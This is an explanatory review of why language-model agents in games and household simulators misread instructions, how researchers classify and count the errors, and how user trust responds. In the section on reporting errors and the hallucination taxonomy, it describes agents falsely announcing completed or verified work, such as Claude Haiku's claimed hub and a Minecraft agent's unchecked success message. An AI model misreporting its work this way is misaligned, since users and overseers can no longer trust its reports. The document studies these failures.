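# How language-model agents misread instructions in simulated worlds and games, and how users' trust responds

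## Giving instructions to an agent in a simulated world

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. When connected to a video game or a household simulator, it can also act. A person types an order in ordinary language, the model turns the order into commands, and a character on the screen digs a trench or opens a fridge. A language model used this way is called an *agent*. It repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sees the result. The game or simulator is called an *interactive environment* because the agent's actions change its state.

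Language-model agents in simulated worlds sometimes misread instructions. For example, an agent may build on the wrong side of a house or reach for a cup that is not in the room. Researchers disagree about why this happens, when an agent should stop and ask for clarification, and whether the mistakes drive users away or mostly don't bother them.

The idea of giving instructions to an agent in a simulated world is more than fifty years old. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that took typed English and moved toy blocks around a display with a simulated robot hand. Winograd wrote its grammar and rules about blocks by hand, and the program started with a full record of every object's size, shape, colour and position. A modern language model learns English from vast amounts of text and can follow much looser instructions,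 but it rarely has such a complete record of the world it acts in.

Much of the research uses a few simulated worlds. Minecraft is a commercial game in which players dig up cubic blocks and build with them. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) has 120 near-photorealistic rooms in which an agent can open a microwave or slice a loaf. *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) has six furnished homes where animated characters carry out everyday activities step by step. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) is a set of 100 simulated household chores, and *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) raises the number to 1,000 activities in 50 scenes, with physics for liquids and soft objects.

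### From words to action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives a compact notation for the cycle. At step $t$ the agent has the goal $g$, in the user's words, the latest observation $o_t$, and the history $H_t$ of what it has seen and done so far. From these it produces some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$. Leaving aside the confidence scores that Matsnev adds,

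$$(r_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, H_t, o_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model. The sign $\sim$ means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same order can lead to different actions on different runs. The action changes the environment, a new observation comes back, and the cycle repeats.

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents into a new Minecraft world. Each agent wrote and ran a short JavaScript program, for example to walk to some coordinates and mine the iron nearby. It then read the text that came back, which gave its position, health and inventory, what it had found, or the error it had hit. None of the agents saw the screen. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds before the agent went on to the next.

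An observation always leaves out part of the scene. After every action, AI2-THOR returns a picture and a data record of the objects. The record marks an object as visible only within a certain distance, 1.5 metres by default, so a mug across the room can appear in the picture but be marked as not visible. Things the agent cannot handle, such as a sticky note on the fridge, are missing from the record entirely. If a user sees the note on the screen and asks for it, an agent working from the record alone has no data about it.

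After observing and before acting, the agent makes a plan, which may be a few sentences of reasoning or an explicit list of steps. In VirtualHome, "watch TV" becomes: walk to television 1, switch on television 1, walk to sofa 1, sit on sofa 1, watch television 1. The numbers identify each object, since a home may contain two televisions. People giving instructions supply much less detail. "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa" omits picking up the remote control and sitting down, because any human listener would fill those in. Puig and colleagues asked online workers to describe household activities and then turn the descriptions into programs containing every step a robot would need. The descriptions averaged 3.2 sentences and the programs 11.6 steps. Although the workers were trying to include every step, raters judged only 64% of a sample of the programs complete, and 8%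 lacked something crucial, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

The agent then acts, and the action may fail. In AI2-THOR, for example, opening the microwave fails if the agent is not near it. An agent that sees the failure in its next observation can walk closer and try again.

### One order, followed through

In *Talking-to-Build*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a Minecraft player wanted an agent to better handle requests such as "build a pool in front of my house". The typed command for a pond in the same experiment takes six numbers: three coordinates, then length, width and depth. The player's request includes none of these numbers, so the agent has to get them some other way.

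When a player says "my house" in Minecraft, the agent must work out which blocks make up a house and, in a village, which house belongs to the speaker, because the game stores the house as blocks with no label.

"In front of" is harder to interpret. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, distinguish three viewpoints the phrase can refer to: the object's own, the speaker's and the listener's. For the pool, these mean the side of the house with the front door, the side facing the player, and the side facing the agent's character. If the player is standing in the back garden, the first two are opposite sides of the house. According to that paper, English speakers prefer their own viewpoint when nobody specifies one. But *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) notes that people frequently use the object's own orientation,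 especially for things like chairs, where a sitter faces a definite way. A house with a front door is presumably similar, though neither paper tested houses. The robot model in the technical report used the camera's viewpoint by default and did not reliably switch even when the prompt explained how to convert. Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, found that leading models struggled to locate targets from directional language even when the query made the observer's position explicit.

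Next, the agent has to choose the pool's size, which the instruction doesn't specify. A pool could be three blocks by three or twenty by ten. The agent also has to consider what already occupies the spot. It can dig through grass, but if there is a flower bed, it can clear the flowers, move the pool, shrink the pool or stop. A player who spent an evening on the flowers will care a lot about which option it chooses.

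Suppose the agent settles on an interpretation and runs its program, which digs a hole, fills it with water and finishes without an error. The next observation shows water where the agent planned to put it, but not whether the player wanted a pool there. The environment's feedback can reveal a failed action, but it reveals a misreading only if the misreading causes a failure. Otherwise, the agent learns what the player wanted only if the player complains or the agent asks.

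Skill at a hard game is weak evidence of skill at interpreting people. The four agents that Faldor and colleagues describe defeated the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. But their written objective named a single criterion, and a line in the server log showed when they had met it. When a player asks for a pool, an agent can't use the log to check whether it built the pool on the side the player had in mind.

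### Ambiguous, underspecified, infeasible

An *ambiguous* instruction has two or more plausible readings that call for different actions. When the user of SHRDLU typed "grasp the pyramid" with three pyramids in the scene, the program did nothing and replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene as well as the sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean putting the pyramid on a block that is already in the box, or moving a pyramid that is on the block into the box. In Winograd's sample dialogue, only the first reading fit the scene, and the program went ahead without asking.

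An *underspecified* instruction leaves out a detail the agent needs in order to act as the user wants. Matsnev's example is "find me a shirt", with no size or colour. A missing detail is harmless if the user does not mind how it turns out. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to a Minecraft building test, whose scoring accepts any arrangement of blocks that meets the stated requirements. One of the test's 723 instructions asks for the concrete frame of a two-storey building with each floor four blocks above the one below. The researchers also call such instructions underspecified, but in a looser sense. A player who would be happy with any modest pool has left out nothing that matters, but the agent cannot tell this player from one with a strong view about the pool's length.

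An *infeasible* instruction is one that no action can fulfil in the environment as it is. When SHRDLU was told to "stack up two pyramids", it tried, failed and answered that it could not. Some test worlds remove such instructions before an agent can encounter them. VirtualHome, for instance, adds any object that a program mentions and the home lacks before it runs the program. This keeps the animation smooth but prevents researchers from seeing how an agent would respond to a request for something missing.

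An instruction can fall into more than one category. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, collected 258 Persian instructions about photographs of homes and offices and marked 23 as ambiguous and 13 as infeasible, with one marked as both. They note that ALFRED, a widely used set of household instructions for AI2-THOR, doesn't label ambiguous or infeasible instructions. The pool order also falls into more than one category. "In front of" is ambiguous, the size is underspecified, and an obstacle that the agent must not touch could make the request infeasible.

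### Grounding, common ground and hallucination

*Grounding* means linking the words in an instruction to the objects, places and states they refer to in the environment, such as linking "my house" to one particular set of blocks. It also includes keeping these links consistent with one another. For example, if a VirtualHome program involves switching on a computer and then typing, the character should ideally type on the keyboard next to that computer, not one in another room.

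*Common ground* is what the user and agent both know and know that they share. If they built a house together an hour ago and the agent's history still includes the work, "my house" probably needs no explanation. If the user built it alone last week, the phrase is less clear to the agent, though the user may feel that it is just as clear. The sticky note on the fridge is a small example of the same problem, because the user sees it and has no reason to suspect that it is missing from the agent's data.

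*Hallucination*, in this setting, means a plan, action or report that refers to objects or states the environment does not contain. A plan to use a toaster is a hallucination if the kitchen has none, even though most kitchens have one. In the dragon run, one agent said it was coming back with twelve blaze powder, a crafting ingredient, one second after its character had burned to death. Another agent's program announced a success that had not happened. The agent retracted the claim two minutes later and attributed the error to an "unguarded script branch", a message the script could post without first checking the result. A player who reads "your pool is ready" in the chat may be seeing the same kind of unchecked message.

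### Trust and its neighbours

Lee and See's much-cited 2004 paper, *Trust in automation*, reviews research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

They place this attitude in a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. For example, a player believes that the agent put the last two walls in the right place, so the player trusts it, intends to leave the pool to it, and then types the order and goes off to do something else. The last step is *reliance*, which covers what a user does: delegating to the agent, accepting its output, and continuing to use it.

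Users may trust an agent and still not use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where engaging it is more effort than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour independently of trust. In a game, players may dig the pool themselves because they enjoy digging, which does not necessarily mean they have lost trust in the agent.

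Some researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which Lee and See call the most widely accepted, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Two questionnaires about trust may therefore measure different things, such as an attitude in one and an intention in the other.

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust falls short of the system's abilities and can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers. Trust can also be matched to particular abilities, which Lee and See call specificity.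 A player might rightly trust an agent to build a straight wall but doubt that it will interpret "in front of" correctly. On this account, a fall in trust after a mistake can be appropriate, because a user who keeps trusting an agent that often misreads directions to follow them is overtrusting it.

Trust can be based on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers made it). According to Lee and See, trust based on several of these tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile. For example, a user who knows only that an agent got the last three orders right has little other reason to trust it when it gets the fourth wrong.

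*Satisfaction* is how pleased the user is with a result or a session. *Willingness to continue* is the intention to keep using the agent, which precedes actually doing so. These measures often rise and fall together, but not always. A player may love a pool on the wrong side of the house but still decide to spell out directions next time, showing high satisfaction and lowered trust. Another may trust the agent very little but keep using it because the alternative is typing six numbers. Paid participants in an experiment usually finish the session whatever happens, so completing it is poor evidence of trust or satisfaction.

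Vulnerability is the part of Lee and See's definition of trust that is hardest to apply to games. A player loses almost nothing if the agent misplaces a pool in a new test world that the experimenter will delete in an hour, so the player has little to trust the agent with. But in a world the player has been building for a year, asking the agent for a pool puts the flower bed at risk.

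## The kinds of error agents make

When an agent is asked to build a pool in front of a house and puts it in the wrong place, it may have interpreted "in front of" differently from the player, picked the neighbour's house, or found the right spot and then typed a wrong coordinate. The player sees the same misplaced pool each time, but the errors need different remedies. Asking the player what "in front of" means before building would help with the first error but wouldn't prevent the mistyped coordinate.

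Researchers have not agreed on how to classify these mistakes. Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs, some in a simulated household, by seven language models, and in *TRACE* they describe the failures as still "not well defined and understood". One workable scheme sorts errors by the stage where they arise: reading the goal, finding the object, planning the steps, choosing a valid action, remembering the instruction, or reporting the result.

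### From reading the goal to reporting the result

The most direct evidence on how agents read goals comes from *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested 18 language models on chores in VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. It tested each part of the agent's job separately. For goal reading, a model received the starting state of the scene and an instruction, and had to list the conditions that should hold at the end. For "serve a meal", every model listed the chicken as being on the table, but the correct goal has it on a plate. For getting a drink, OpenAI's GPT-4o listed an open freezer among the final conditions. Opening the freezer is only a step toward getting the drink, and an agent working from that list would leave the door open.

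Agents in *EmbodiedEval* (2025) confidently described objects that were not in the room and failed to find laptops and keys that were there. They also misinterpreted directions such as "to my left", which pose the same kind of difficulty as "in front of" the house.

At the planning stage, the typical error is a missing step. In Li and colleagues' tests, models planned to take an item out of a closed container without opening it, or to have a character do something else while still sitting down. Models also added steps, such as opening a box that was already open.

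An agent with a sound plan can still send a bad command. In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models control a simulated robot arm with seven whole numbers: three for position, three for orientation, and one to open or close the gripper. A model may know that it should pick up the cup but send numbers that close the gripper beside it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a stranger error, "action mismatch", in which the agent concludes that it should take one action and then issues another.

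Forgetting is easy to confuse with misunderstanding. *ChatShop* (2024), which put agents in a simulated shop, separates "reversion", where the agent loses track of something the shopper asked for, from "misinterpretation", where it never understood the request. If a player says that the flower bed must stay and the agent digs it up two hours later, the log is the only way to tell whether the agent ever understood the rule.

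Agents can also make errors at the last stage, when they report what they did. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on office software, and one of its logs shows a false report from start to finish. The task was to create a hub, the software's name for a shared collection of files, and add certain results files to it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 found the eight files but used the wrong function and got back empty values. It looked again and saw only an unrelated collection named "Favorites". It then announced that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result.

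The boundaries between stages are not sharp. Li and colleagues treat the chicken without a plate as a misread goal, but they describe "put the turkey on the table" as an order with an unspoken step, putting the turkey on a plate first, and missing that step would be nearly the same mistake.

### How often each kind occurs

Several studies report the share of errors of each type, though each study counts something different. The table includes figures from *Robobench* (2025), a test of models as planners for robots.

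| Study | Models | Share of what | Error shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 100 BEHAVIOR chores | missing step 36%, wrong order 9%, nonexistent object or action 1%, action the object does not allow 1% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | o1-preview | 100 BEHAVIOR chores | missing step 6%, extra step 3%, action the object does not allow 2% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | errors in failed household tasks | planning 55%, reasoning 41%, perception 4% |
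| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | errors in failed robot-arm tasks | planning 44%, perception 33% |
| *Robobench*, 2025 | several image-reading models | planning failures | breaking physical or spatial limits 25%, confusing objects or settings 24% |
| Pysklo and colleagues, 2026 | nine, including DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3,955 office-software runs, often with several errors each | reasoning 53.6%, wrong parameters 43.3%, hallucination 36.8%, unfinished work 29.5% |

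Planning errors are the most common type in every study that counts them separately. *Robobench* concludes that most failures come from turning reasoning into executable actions, not from misunderstanding instructions. Yang and colleagues found three main types of error in 110 failed runs, and none of the three was misreading an instruction.

These tests are poorly suited to finding misreadings, so their results offer only limited reassurance to the player who wants a pool. The researchers fixed each task's goal in advance, and Yang and colleagues cleaned up the wording of their household instructions so that agents could solve more of them. The cleanup presumably removed some of the instructions an agent would be most likely to misread.

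When Li and colleagues tested goal reading separately, the results were much worse in VirtualHome than in BEHAVIOR, the other simulator. In VirtualHome, only 26% of the conditions GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found 59% of the correct ones. In BEHAVIOR, the figures were about 77% and 82%. The researchers attribute the gap to VirtualHome's goals, which include tasks as open as "work" and allow many possible end states. The scores depend on the annotators' list of correct conditions, so some of the "wrong" ones may be harmless.

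The shares of each kind of error also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o and o1-preview both date from 2024, yet o1-preview left out a necessary step only a sixth as often as GPT-4o on the same chores. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) reports on newer models in the EmbodiedBench environments, where they could also call extra tools. The largest category in the two household environments was "ignored output", at 47% and 43% of error cases, which means these agents often had the information and did not use it.

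### What counts as hallucination

Li and colleagues' 1% for GPT-4o and Pysklo and colleagues' 36.8% measure different things. Li and colleagues count a plan as a hallucination if it names an object or action the simulator does not have. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines agent hallucinations much more broadly, as "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence, which could cover almost any mistake an agent makes without hesitating.

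*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes a position in between, defining a hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, history, or current observation. Clicking a button that is not on the page is a hallucination by this definition, but trying to walk without first standing up is a planning error, because the agent has not misperceived or made up anything.

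Pysklo and colleagues draw the line at assertion: the agent must state something invented as though it were true. They distinguish five main kinds, which carry over to Minecraft without much trouble:

- An invented *parameter* is a made-up value, such as coordinates for a house the agent never located. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash opened a private chat, received its ID, and two steps later used a different ID that it had made up.
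- An invented *action* is a claim to have done something that does not appear in the log, such as "I moved the flowers first".
- An invented *outcome* is a claim of success against the evidence, like Claude Haiku's hub.
- An invented *capability* is a belief that a command exists or can do something when it doesn't or can't.
- Invented *context* is information that appears nowhere in the instructions or the software's replies, such as a preference the player never expressed.

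Forgetting and guessing fall outside their definition, and they classify both as reasoning errors.

Even ordinary errors can get different labels under these definitions. When an agent opens a box it has already opened, Li and colleagues label the error an additional step, Zhang and colleagues a hallucination (the action contradicts the agent's history), and Pysklo and colleagues a failure to keep track of the state. *EmbodiedEval* counts overlooking a laptop in plain view as a hallucination, although the agent has invented nothing. If the agent chooses a five-by-five pool without asking, Pysklo and colleagues would call that an assumption. Zhang and colleagues could call it a hallucination, since their definition includes acting on intentions the user never stated. *TRAIL* (2025), a scheme for labelling agents' logs, puts misunderstanding the task under decision making and reserves hallucination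 for errors such as invented tool results.

A narrow sense like Li and colleagues' is more useful for studying misread instructions, because guessing the length of a pool and reporting a pool that isn't there are different problems. Asking the player a question would prevent only the first.

The choice of definition also affects the published rates. Pysklo and colleagues' 36.8% excludes invented parameters, which they count with the other parameter errors. Zhang and colleagues found hallucination rates between about 26% and 44%, depending on the model. They deliberately froze earlier runs just before a point where agents tend to hallucinate, such as a request for something unachievable, and asked each model for the next action. A second language model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on about three quarters of a sample. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they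 are a poor guide to how often a player would encounter a hallucination in ordinary play.

### How an early error spreads

An agent's reasoning $r_t$ and action $a_t$ at one step usually become part of the history $H_{t+1}$ that the model reads at the next. If $r_t$ contains a false statement, the model then reads it alongside its real observations, with nothing to mark it as false.

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that was messaging several coworkers about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open a chat with Mark, but its command was malformed and the screen still plainly showed Mike's chat. The agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

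Misread goals cause later errors in the same way. In one case from *AgentGym2* (2026), an agent misinterpreted what a data-analysis task required, and the error carried through the analysis into the final answers. Agents also often fail to recover from their mistakes. Yang and colleagues attributed 17% of GPT-4o's errors in household tasks to failures of reflection, in which the model did not recognise a planning mistake in its own history.

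The best-known example comes from an agent that played *Pokémon Blue* with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, described in an appendix to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). After every 100 turns, the software around the model replaced the detailed record with a summary, and after every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of main and secondary goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model read the same material and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes.

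In *Pokémon Blue*, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and hands it over. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called Tea, which does not exist in *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini had apparently picked up the remakes' version in training. It decided several times that it needed the Tea, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

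The agent had a clear goal, to beat the game, and the error entered at the planning stage, as a step involving an object that wasn't there. The notes then helped such errors persist. The Google report calls this "context poisoning": once false information about the game has reached the goals and summaries, it can take a very long time to remove, and the agent may keep pursuing something impossible. Summaries probably make this worse, because they can preserve a conclusion after the observations that would contradict it are gone. In another episode, the agent planned to walk in and out of a house, hoping that a guard would move.

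The second copy of the model, which served as a critic, did not reliably help. The report lists it, along with the goal-setting, as a source of these fixations. This may be because the critic was the same model reading the same notes. For a second run, the developer told the agent to act like a newcomer to the game and disregard what it knew. This avoided several hallucinations, but may also have deprived the agent of knowledge it needed elsewhere.

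Because one error can cause others, counting every error in a run can mislead. *Aegis* (2025) therefore classifies each of 142 failed runs by the first subtask that failed, and ignores slips that the agent corrected itself. *AgentDebug* applies the same idea to repair. It sorts failures into memory, reflection, planning, action and system errors, finds the one that caused the others, and gives the agent feedback on it. Success rates rose by a relative 26% across household, web-shopping and general-assistant tasks, which suggests that many failed runs are recoverable if the first mistake is identified.

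### What automatic checks catch

Software can check an agent's work at several levels. The simplest is format. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) separates answers that break the required format from correctly formatted answers with the wrong content, and a program can reject the first kind immediately. The next level is execution, where the simulator rejects impossible actions, such as taking milk out of a closed fridge. Agents use these rejections. When Yang and colleagues removed the environment's feedback, GPT-4o's success rate on basic household tasks dropped by 10%.

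A plan can pass both checks and still fail to achieve the goal. On the 100 BEHAVIOR chores, 50 of the model Mistral Large's plans ran without an error, but only 33 achieved the goal. So at least 17 plans contained only valid commands but left the chore undone.

Catching those errors requires checking the result. Pysklo and colleagues record the state of the software before and after each run, list everything the agent added, deleted or changed, and compare the list with the changes the task required. An unexpected change fails the whole task, even if the agent did everything else correctly. What the agent says about its work doesn't affect the outcome, so Claude Haiku got no credit for its announcement. A similar comparison of blocks in Minecraft would reveal a missing pool, and also a missing flower bed.

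But someone first has to list the expected changes, as researchers do for every task in a benchmark. A player who types one sentence about a pool hasn't written such a list. The agent could write it, but any misreading of the instruction would carry over into the list.

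## The view that agents follow habits of language over the scene

Gemini's long search for the Tea in *Pokémon Blue* fits a well-known explanation of agents' errors. A language model learns from text which things usually go together, such as laundry and washing machines, kitchens and toasters, or thirsty Pokémon guards and Tea. When an instruction leaves something out, the model fills the gap with what usually goes there, sometimes even when the scene shows that it is missing. On this view, an agent that puts a pool in the wrong place may have understood the sentence but relied too much on what people normally write about pools and houses, and too little on the blocks in front of it.

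Researchers can test this explanation by changing the scene and keeping the wording the same. If the explanation is right, the agent's plan should change less than the new scene requires.

### The evidence from picture captions

The idea comes from research on programs that describe photographs. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) discuss a program that reported a fork beside a plate of broccoli when there was none. To find out where such errors came from, they trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the previous words alone. For the broccoli picture, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The word model's top prediction for the end of the sentence was "fork". Captioning programs that hallucinated more also tended to make errors that matched the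 word model's predictions.

The same paper introduced CHAIR, a measure that researchers still use:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of all mentioned objects}}$$

One program described a picture as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The picture showed the woman and the phone but no bench, so one of the three things named was missing and the caption scores 33%.

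CHAIR depends heavily on how much a model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the score of one model, LLaVA, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". They proposed a second measure, POPE, which asks a model yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about absent objects, and in the hardest version, these are objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

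Li, Du and colleagues also checked which objects the models invented. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects, depending on the model, were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the image collection. The collection labels 80 kinds of object, so ten kinds picked at random would account for about an eighth of the invented objects. Researchers call this tendency *co-occurrence bias*.

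Things that appear together in sentences also appear together in rooms, so these counts can't show whether the habit comes from text or from pictures. *NoLan* (2026) offers some evidence that it comes from text. The paper separately tested the image-reading component of a later version of LLaVA on cases where the model hallucinated. That component could usually tell whether the object was there, so the error came later, once the language model took over. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) used pictures of dining tables with no person, cup or bottle. The model often reported them anyway, but did so much less after the researchers removed a few components of its internal representation that they had linked to text patterns.

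A model can also read a picture correctly and then answer against it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, used a photograph of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. The model had to fill the blank in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". For this caption, their measure of the pull of the words is

$$p_{\text{ling}} = \frac{P(\text{volleyball} \mid \text{caption})}{P(\text{volleyball} \mid \text{caption}) + P(\text{soccer} \mid \text{caption})},$$

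where both probabilities come from the model without the picture. A score of 0.99 means that the words alone make volleyball 99 times as likely as soccer. The researchers then asked direct questions, such as whether the women were playing soccer. Even when a model answered all of these correctly, it completed captions wrongly more often if the score was 0.99 or higher.

But the difference was only 2 to 8 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at about 90% or above, so models that read a simple scene correctly usually answered according to it. Fang and colleagues report that the bias is getting hard to observe in stronger models when the picture is this plain.

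### Changing the room and keeping the order

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, brought the question to agents. They started from the goal-reading test in Embodied Agent Interface, which gives the model the scene as a text list of objects and has it write out the goal. They then made the instruction and the scene disagree, in four ways:

- *Distractor injection* adds an absent object to the instruction. "Place books on the shelf" becomes "Place books on the shelf. Be sure not to bump into the printer", in a room with no printer.
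- *Object removal* deletes something the task needs from the scene, such as the washing machine from a laundry task.
- *Synonym substitution* renames objects in the scene list but not in the instruction. The user asks for the soap to go in the bucket, and the list contains detergent and a pail.
- *Scene-task contradiction* swaps in an unrelated scene. The user wants soap in the washing machine, and the only objects are a table and a plate.

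This produced 2,574 prompts, 1,596 in VirtualHome and 978 in BEHAVIOR, which the researchers gave to 12 models. They scored the answers with versions of both captioning measures:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad P_O = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{absent objects asked about}}.$$

$C_O$ applies CHAIR to goals. $P_O$ modifies POPE to check whether a model's written goal mentions an object, instead of asking the model whether the object is in the picture.

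For example, suppose the researchers delete the soap and the washing machine from a laundry scene, and the model's goal mentions a jacket, a basket and a washing machine. One of the three mentioned objects is absent, so $C_O$ is 33%. The goal mentions one of the two deleted objects, so $P_O$ is 50%. If the goal had also mentioned three objects that were in the scene, $C_O$ would have fallen to 17% and $P_O$ would have stayed the same.

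The table gives $C_O$ in VirtualHome for some of the models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
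| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 1.3% | 2.1% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 16.2% | 52.6% |

Nearly every model did worst in contradictory scenes. GPT-4o almost never mentioned an absent object in the unaltered tasks, but in contradictory scenes more than a third of the objects it mentioned were absent. Gemini 2.0 Flash did far better, so the failure was not inevitable even for models of that period. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0, and reasoning before answering doubled the rate at which it mentioned absent objects in contradictory scenes.

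Rates were generally lower in BEHAVIOR, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned no absent objects in contradictory scenes, though GPT-4o reached 31.9%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the difference to VirtualHome's more open instructions. A task like writing an email leaves the model to supply objects such as the computer and keyboard, and it will sometimes supply the wrong ones.

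The laundry task result most directly suggests a habit of association. When the researchers removed both the soap and the washing machine, models tended to bring back the washing machine but not the soap. The researchers call this a strong co-occurrence bias.

A small additional test used three models that accept images. In VirtualHome scenes with distractors, Gemma 3 12B mentioned 37% of the absent objects when it had only a picture of the room, 33% when it had only the text list, and 24% when it had both. The other two models showed the same pattern. This fits the view that habit and evidence compete, which predicts that more evidence should help. But the test covered only distractors, because the other manipulations would have required new pictures of altered rooms.

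### What the scores count

In some of these errors, the agent uses the wrong name for an object that is present rather than believing in one that is absent. In the bucket example, one model's goal put the "bucket" next to the basin and the detergent in the "pail", so it had clearly matched both names to one object. Chakraborty and colleagues count "bucket" as a hallucination because the scene list no longer contains that word. A simulator would reject the unknown name, but a player who asked for a bucket and got a pail would have no reason to object. When Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR, they instead mapped synonyms to the same object before counting. The choice matters considerably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose 31.0% rate for synonyms is more than twice its rate in contradictory scenes.

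The printer example is odd in a different way, because the model added a condition that the agent must not touch the printer, even though there was no printer in the room. The condition therefore holds automatically, and the books still end up on the shelf.

In both examples the supposedly invented word came from the user, which is a problem for the explanation. A model that merely repeats the instruction will score badly in a contradictory scene, whether or not habits of association play a part. The laundry result is better evidence, since a version of the instruction that the researchers print names both the soap and the washing machine, and copying should have restored both. But co-occurrence isn't the only possible reason for that result. The whole task depends on the washing machine, while the soap is an extra, and Chakraborty and colleagues observe that models restore core objects more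 than peripheral ones. They don't count how often the words occur together in text, as Li, Du and colleagues did for objects in images, so both explanations remain possible.

The scores also cover only the written goals, and no agent carried out these plans. An agent that went looking for the washing machine would not find it and might then correct itself. The 36.8% is therefore a rate of mistaken mentions in written goals, under conditions designed to produce them.

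### Telling the agent that the object isn't there

If habit is the cause, drawing a model's attention to the scene should help. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two messages for doing this with three small models. One said only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene and asked for a revision. The other named the objects that were absent from the scene.

Naming the distractor objects nearly solved the problem. Gemma 2 9B originally mentioned 81% of them, compared with 65% after the general message and 5% after the specific message, which named them. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 14B also mentioned almost none after the specific message. Naming the objects worked less well in contradictory scenes, where the three models still mentioned between 25% and 42% of the absent objects.

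Users have the least need for this remedy where it works best, because software that can identify every absent object in a goal could reject the goal without querying the model again. Identifying absent objects is easy in VirtualHome, which keeps a list of every object, but harder in Minecraft, which has no such entry for "my house".

Feedback from the game may be even less useful, because it often reveals only that something failed. Minecraft is a good place to test this, since models already have some knowledge of its recipes. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, added wrong ingredients to the recipes for 42% of all items, but to only 8% of a set of common tools and their materials, which people presumably write about more.

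In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) then deliberately made the memories wrong by changing which action (mining, crafting or smelting) produced certain items in a text version of the game. Their agent, built on a small Qwen model, was told only whether each attempt had succeeded. When the model was left to revise its own beliefs about actions, the agent learned the correct ingredients for 93% of 67 items under the normal rules and 12% under the altered ones. It also got 12% with no correction of actions.

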